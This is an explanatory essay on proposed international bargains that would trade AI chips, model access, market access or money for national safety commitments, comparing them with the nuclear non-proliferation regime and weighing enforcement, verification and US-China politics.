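Several researchers have proposed bargains in which countries would receive chips, AI models, market access or money in return for adopting safety rules. Most of these proposals borrow from the nuclear non-proliferation bargain, and none has made much progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international plans to govern computing power as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. The prospects for such bargains depend largely on what a country could keep if it broke its promise, and on whether others would detect the breach.

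### The main proposals

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes an agreement among countries, adapted from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Members would regulate their most advanced AI developers, share the benefits of safe systems with poorer members, and together keep chips and cloud computing from countries that didn't join. The benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation, and the restrictions would stop outsiders from undercutting it. O'Keefe thinks the United States and its allies could enforce this because they contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

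Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes two institutions. An International AI Agency would promote access and monitor safety, like the IAEA. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) relies more on trade. It proposes a new organisation to certify countries that regulate AI adequately. Countries without certification would lose access to members' markets and possibly to chips.

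Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, compare three things that rich countries could share: resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. They think conditional sharing could persuade more countries to adopt safety standards, but warn that powerful states could also use it for coercion. They recommend starting immediately with low-risk help, such as digital infrastructure.

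Some later proposals aim to stop or limit the development of the most powerful systems, so they would have to offer countries more in return. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a staged agreement led by the United States and China. Countries would first pool resources to benefit from AI without each paying for a complete programme, and verified limits would come later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that broad limits also mean giving up some of AI's benefits, which is why most such proposals plan for the agreement to end. A country that had closed its own programme would want to know what it would receive after the agreement ended.

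### One bargain, step by step

As an example of Trager and colleagues' scheme, suppose a country with no leading AI developers wants to host large data centres and sell AI services abroad.

A country certified by the organisation could sell AI products, and other goods made with the help of AI, to every participating state. Those states could also require certification before exporting chips and models to a country, though a supplier could still refuse to deliver to a certified country for other reasons.

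In return, the country would require licences for large training projects, the firms that run them, and data centres above a size such as 1,000 specialised chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who trained frontier models. For training projects, Trager and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ operations (basic calculations). By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took about 20 times as many, so regulators would have to keep revising the threshold, as expected in the proposal.

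The organisation would check compliance by examining the country rather than its companies. It would assess whether the right laws existed and whether officials could enforce them, much as the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, assesses national controls on money laundering. National regulators would oversee the developers, which would make it harder for international inspectors to learn trade secrets. A country that could not afford its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its firms, but would have to impose any penalties itself.

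If the country stopped enforcing its rules, it would lose its certificate. Other members would then be required by their own laws to close their markets to its AI products and stop exporting chips to it. Trager and colleagues suggest making such laws a condition of membership. Governments often fail to punish a broken agreement because each would rather leave the burden to others. Under these laws, the penalties would apply automatically unless a government changed its own law. Aviation already works a little like this, since the American regulator can ban a country's airlines if the country falls short of international safety standards.

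The penalty would be credible against a small country but much less so against the United States or China, because cutting off either would hurt the other members badly. Trager and colleagues accept that if one important market left, others could follow. Import bans would also be hard to enforce, because so many goods now involve AI somewhere in their production that customs officials could rarely tell which models a manufacturer had used.

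### Which kinds of access can a supplier withdraw?

A safety commitment has to last for years, so the supplier needs something it can withhold if the other side stops complying. The main forms of access differ greatly in how much the supplier can withhold later.

| Form of access | Can the supplier withdraw it? | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, almost at once | Whatever it has already produced with the model |
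| Rented computing power | Yes, and the supplier can also ration it | Any models it has trained and copied elsewhere |
| Shipped chips | No, but the supplier can refuse to send more | Working hardware that gradually falls behind |
| Released model weights | No | The model and every modified version |
| Trained people | No | Their skills, unless they emigrate |
| Money paid in instalments | Only future payments | Whatever it has bought |

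O'Keefe worries about a country that joins, collects chips or weights, and then leaves. Chips would be especially useful to such a country because, unlike a reactor that depends on imported fuel, they need only electricity to run. Suppliers could refuse to sell replacements, but the full effect would take years. Controls built into the hardware might one day let a supplier limit what an exported chip can do, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they are not yet good enough for governments to rely on.

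Suppliers can't take training back either, but the recipient country may lose it if the people trained move abroad. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. Suppliers also have no need to take back training they would be glad for the recipient to keep, such as courses in testing models or reporting incidents, so countries could offer these courses without asking for safety commitments in return.

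Metered cloud services give suppliers the most control, but recipients may not trust them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to Fable and the more capable Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public altogether. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the government had lifted the controls on Fable by mid-July. Foreign customers lost the service even though they had not broken any safety agreement. A government that had accepted safety rules in return for cloud access would still have been bound by those rules after losing access.

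An independent certifier could reduce this problem if suppliers promised to cut off access only after it had found a violation. Trager and colleagues' scheme would not give certified countries any such guarantee of supply. Adding one would make the bargain more attractive to recipients, but it would also limit what the American government could do in an emergency, and it is hard to imagine any recent administration accepting that limit.

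### Chips for safety

In the most disputed version of the bargain, the United States would ease its chip controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment just before the May 2026 summit, urged the American government to reject any such deal and called a wider bargain to relax AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". Singer preferred narrow talks about testing for extreme risks, which each side would join because it accepted that the risks were real. Sheehan, also of Carnegie, opposes the trade because China might do the safety work half-heartedly under such a deal.

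The table suggests another reason to reject the trade, which is that the United States would give China something it could not take back in return for promises that American officials could not easily check. More chips could also make cheating easier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause on frontier AI agreed by two rivals. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed work would reach the frozen frontier sooner, and its rival would have less time to respond. In one example, the two can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on illustrative numbers, but the mechanism implies that a pause might not last as long if the weaker side received chips for agreeing to it.

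Supporters of some exchange can reply that the United States already trades access to chips, but for money rather than safety. In August 2025, Trump let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, which made the controls "something like a bargaining chip" (Fortune, 2025). That December he allowed sales of high-end chips for a 25 percent share, according to *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. Supporters can argue that if American officials are going to allow the sales anyway, they might as well ask for safety measures too. This is a fair point against people who accept the sales and object only to the exchange, but not against people who oppose both.

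A rival also has little reason to accept limits that would keep it permanently behind. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to research summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. China might react similarly today. Kimmel discusses Plan A, a proposed deal with China that would include declarations of computing power and a pause in AI training by 2029, and warns that Beijing may see such offers as a covert way to contain it. Dennis and colleagues suggest that if the United States became extremely dominant in AI, it could share some benefits with competitors to reassure them about their basic interests. They add that this would pose greater political and security difficulties than sharing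 with other countries.

China may not want American chips enough to make safety commitments in return, which is the weakest part of the case for an exchange. FDD reported that Chinese authorities planned to limit purchases of some of the chips that Trump had approved. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) found that licensed chips were still not moving in September 2026. *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (MLex, 2026) reports that chip controls were absent from the May summit partly because getting relief from them had become less urgent for China. According to *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026), this is because Chinese officials see American chips as a vulnerability that the United States could exploit at any time, and they would accept worse chips for a while to avoid that.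 The American power to cut off supply, which is supposed to enforce the bargain, has therefore also made the offer less attractive.

Access to models might be worth more to China. In 2026 a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. Supervised use of such a model to find and repair flaws in Chinese software would be a better reward than a shipment of chips, because it would be narrow, revocable and useful for safety in itself. But the same model could help find flaws in American software, and the industry analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, calls the idea "politically radioactive" in Washington.

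### Keeping safety talks separate

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks, instead of negotiating a trade. Chip controls, open-source policy and access to American models would be off the agenda. Each country would then adopt whatever it found useful, without waiting for the other. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as an example. In their view, each government already favoured the policy for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and how to announce it.

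This approach would also keep the United States from using safety to win an argument about access. MacCarthy and Schonander say the United States should not use safety talks to press China to abandon open-source models, because China would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry.

People who disagree about export controls can agree to keep them separate from safety talks. MacCarthy thinks the controls mainly speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants to tighten them but keep them out of the safety talks. Kimmel would leave them to economic negotiators. But McGuire differs from MacCarthy and Schonander about the purpose of the talks, because he hopes for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's.

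Safety talks kept separate from negotiations over access can produce only what each government would have been willing to do anyway. That includes a good deal, such as warnings about incidents and better testing methods, but probably not delaying a profitable model or admitting foreign inspectors to a data centre. Anyone who believes that measures this demanding are necessary will eventually need to offer something in return or convince both governments that the danger justifies them.

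### How well does the nuclear comparison hold?

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the NPT and the IAEA among the strongest precedents for AI agreements with binding rules and inspections. AI looks easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, the number of suppliers. Belfield notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A few governments could therefore deny advanced chips to almost anyone, at least until China or someone else builds a complete supply chain.

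The comparison with uranium is much weaker for the models trained on the chips, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them endlessly, whereas uranium that one country uses is unavailable to another. A nuclear fuel bank could keep account of what it lends, but a bank of model weights would lose control of a model the first time a borrower leaked it. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

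Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Nuclear suppliers can sell a country a power reactor and refuse it an enrichment plant, but the same AI chips can run a hospital's diagnostic system or search for software flaws. O'Keefe acknowledges that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Withholding chips therefore does more damage to ordinary development than withholding uranium, and gives developing countries a better reason to object.

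Governments controlled early nuclear technology, but private companies hold most of the best AI models. A government that promises to share a model has to buy access or compel the company to provide it. It also has to regulate companies whose success it may depend on. O'Keefe worries that governments will be lenient with their national champions, and thinks the bargain would be even harder to maintain if governments developed frontier AI themselves.

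Verification may be the most serious difference between AI and nuclear technology. An IAEA inspector can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium without being able to build a bomb. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no physical equivalent, and that checking them requires an inspector as capable as the developer. An international agency would struggle to recruit such inspectors, and their home governments might not want them to work there.

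Two approaches might get around this. The nuclear-analogy review describes Mauricio Baker's argument that verification could become about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. It also describes a proposal called "NPT+", which would allow a limited number of countries to have advanced AI, set norms for its use and share the benefits, with less need for intrusive monitoring. Inspectors could use Baker's approach to check how much computing a country does, but neither approach would let them determine whether a particular model was safe.

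Finally, openly available models reduce the value of promised access. Countries promised nuclear technology under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty had no freely downloadable equivalent. By early 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2, and most of the world could use free models close to the frontier. China's models are almost all open, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing is using them to court other countries. A government that can get a good model without conditions will not accept many conditions for a slightly better one. It may still need computing power to run the model, so chips and data centres would keep more of their value as rewards.

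### Rivals at the frontier and countries that import AI

These differences make a broad bargain between the United States and China unlikely. China wants American chips less than it did, the United States could not take them back, and neither country has a good way to check the other's models. Trager and colleagues note that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than they did over nuclear technology, when all five recognised nuclear powers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

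The two governments do share an interest in keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other small groups. This could support an agreement closer to the NPT, in which the leading powers restrict what everyone else can obtain. It would be easier to negotiate than limits on their own models, but most of the burden would fall on countries that had little part in writing it. Critics have made the same complaint about the NPT for decades.

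A bargain looks more plausible with countries that depend on imported AI. Many of them badly want computing power, and trading access for safety commitments works best when one side values access and has no strong reason of its own to adopt a safety measure. The supplier would also risk less, since few of these countries could overtake it with a modest number of chips.

Importing countries could offer safety commitments in exchange for access, even though most of them train no frontier models. They could promise to stop smugglers from diverting chips, protect model weights stored in their data centres, refuse to host unlicensed training, and report incidents. Inspectors can check some of these promises by counting hardware. The promises would matter more as data centres spread, because a developer trying to avoid one country's rules could otherwise rent computing power in another.

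The United States has already tried sorting chip importers into groups. A Biden administration rule, described by the Carnegie Endowment in May 2025, gave close allies almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, denied them to countries under arms embargoes, and set intermediate restrictions for most of the world. Before the rule took effect, the Trump administration was already planning to repeal it. An importer that had changed its laws to qualify would have had to start again.

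Suppliers would also have to compete. O'Keefe expects China to offer technology with fewer conditions, and the World AI Cooperation Organization promises not to place unnecessary restrictions on its members. A Western offer would therefore have to be generous or ask for fairly little. Importers might accept requirements for incident reporting and secure data centres, but they would probably reject a ban on open models because they benefit from them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine safety.

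Importers with large markets could also demand safety commitments. In Trager and colleagues' scheme, importers can refuse AI products from countries without adequate safety rules, so they would be trading access to their own markets. The European Union, India or Brazil could require a developer to pass certain tests before selling its models there. None would have to give up chips or trust a foreign government for continued supply. The main difficulty would be agreeing on the tests.

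*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) shows that these jurisdictions are far from a common standard. Almost all of them cover the same four functions in similar terms, but they differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define which general-purpose models their rules cover, only the European Union and South Korea add a numerical threshold. The rest could agree to ask developers for the same test results without first rewriting their definitions, and a developer that wanted to sell in all of them would have good reason to comply.
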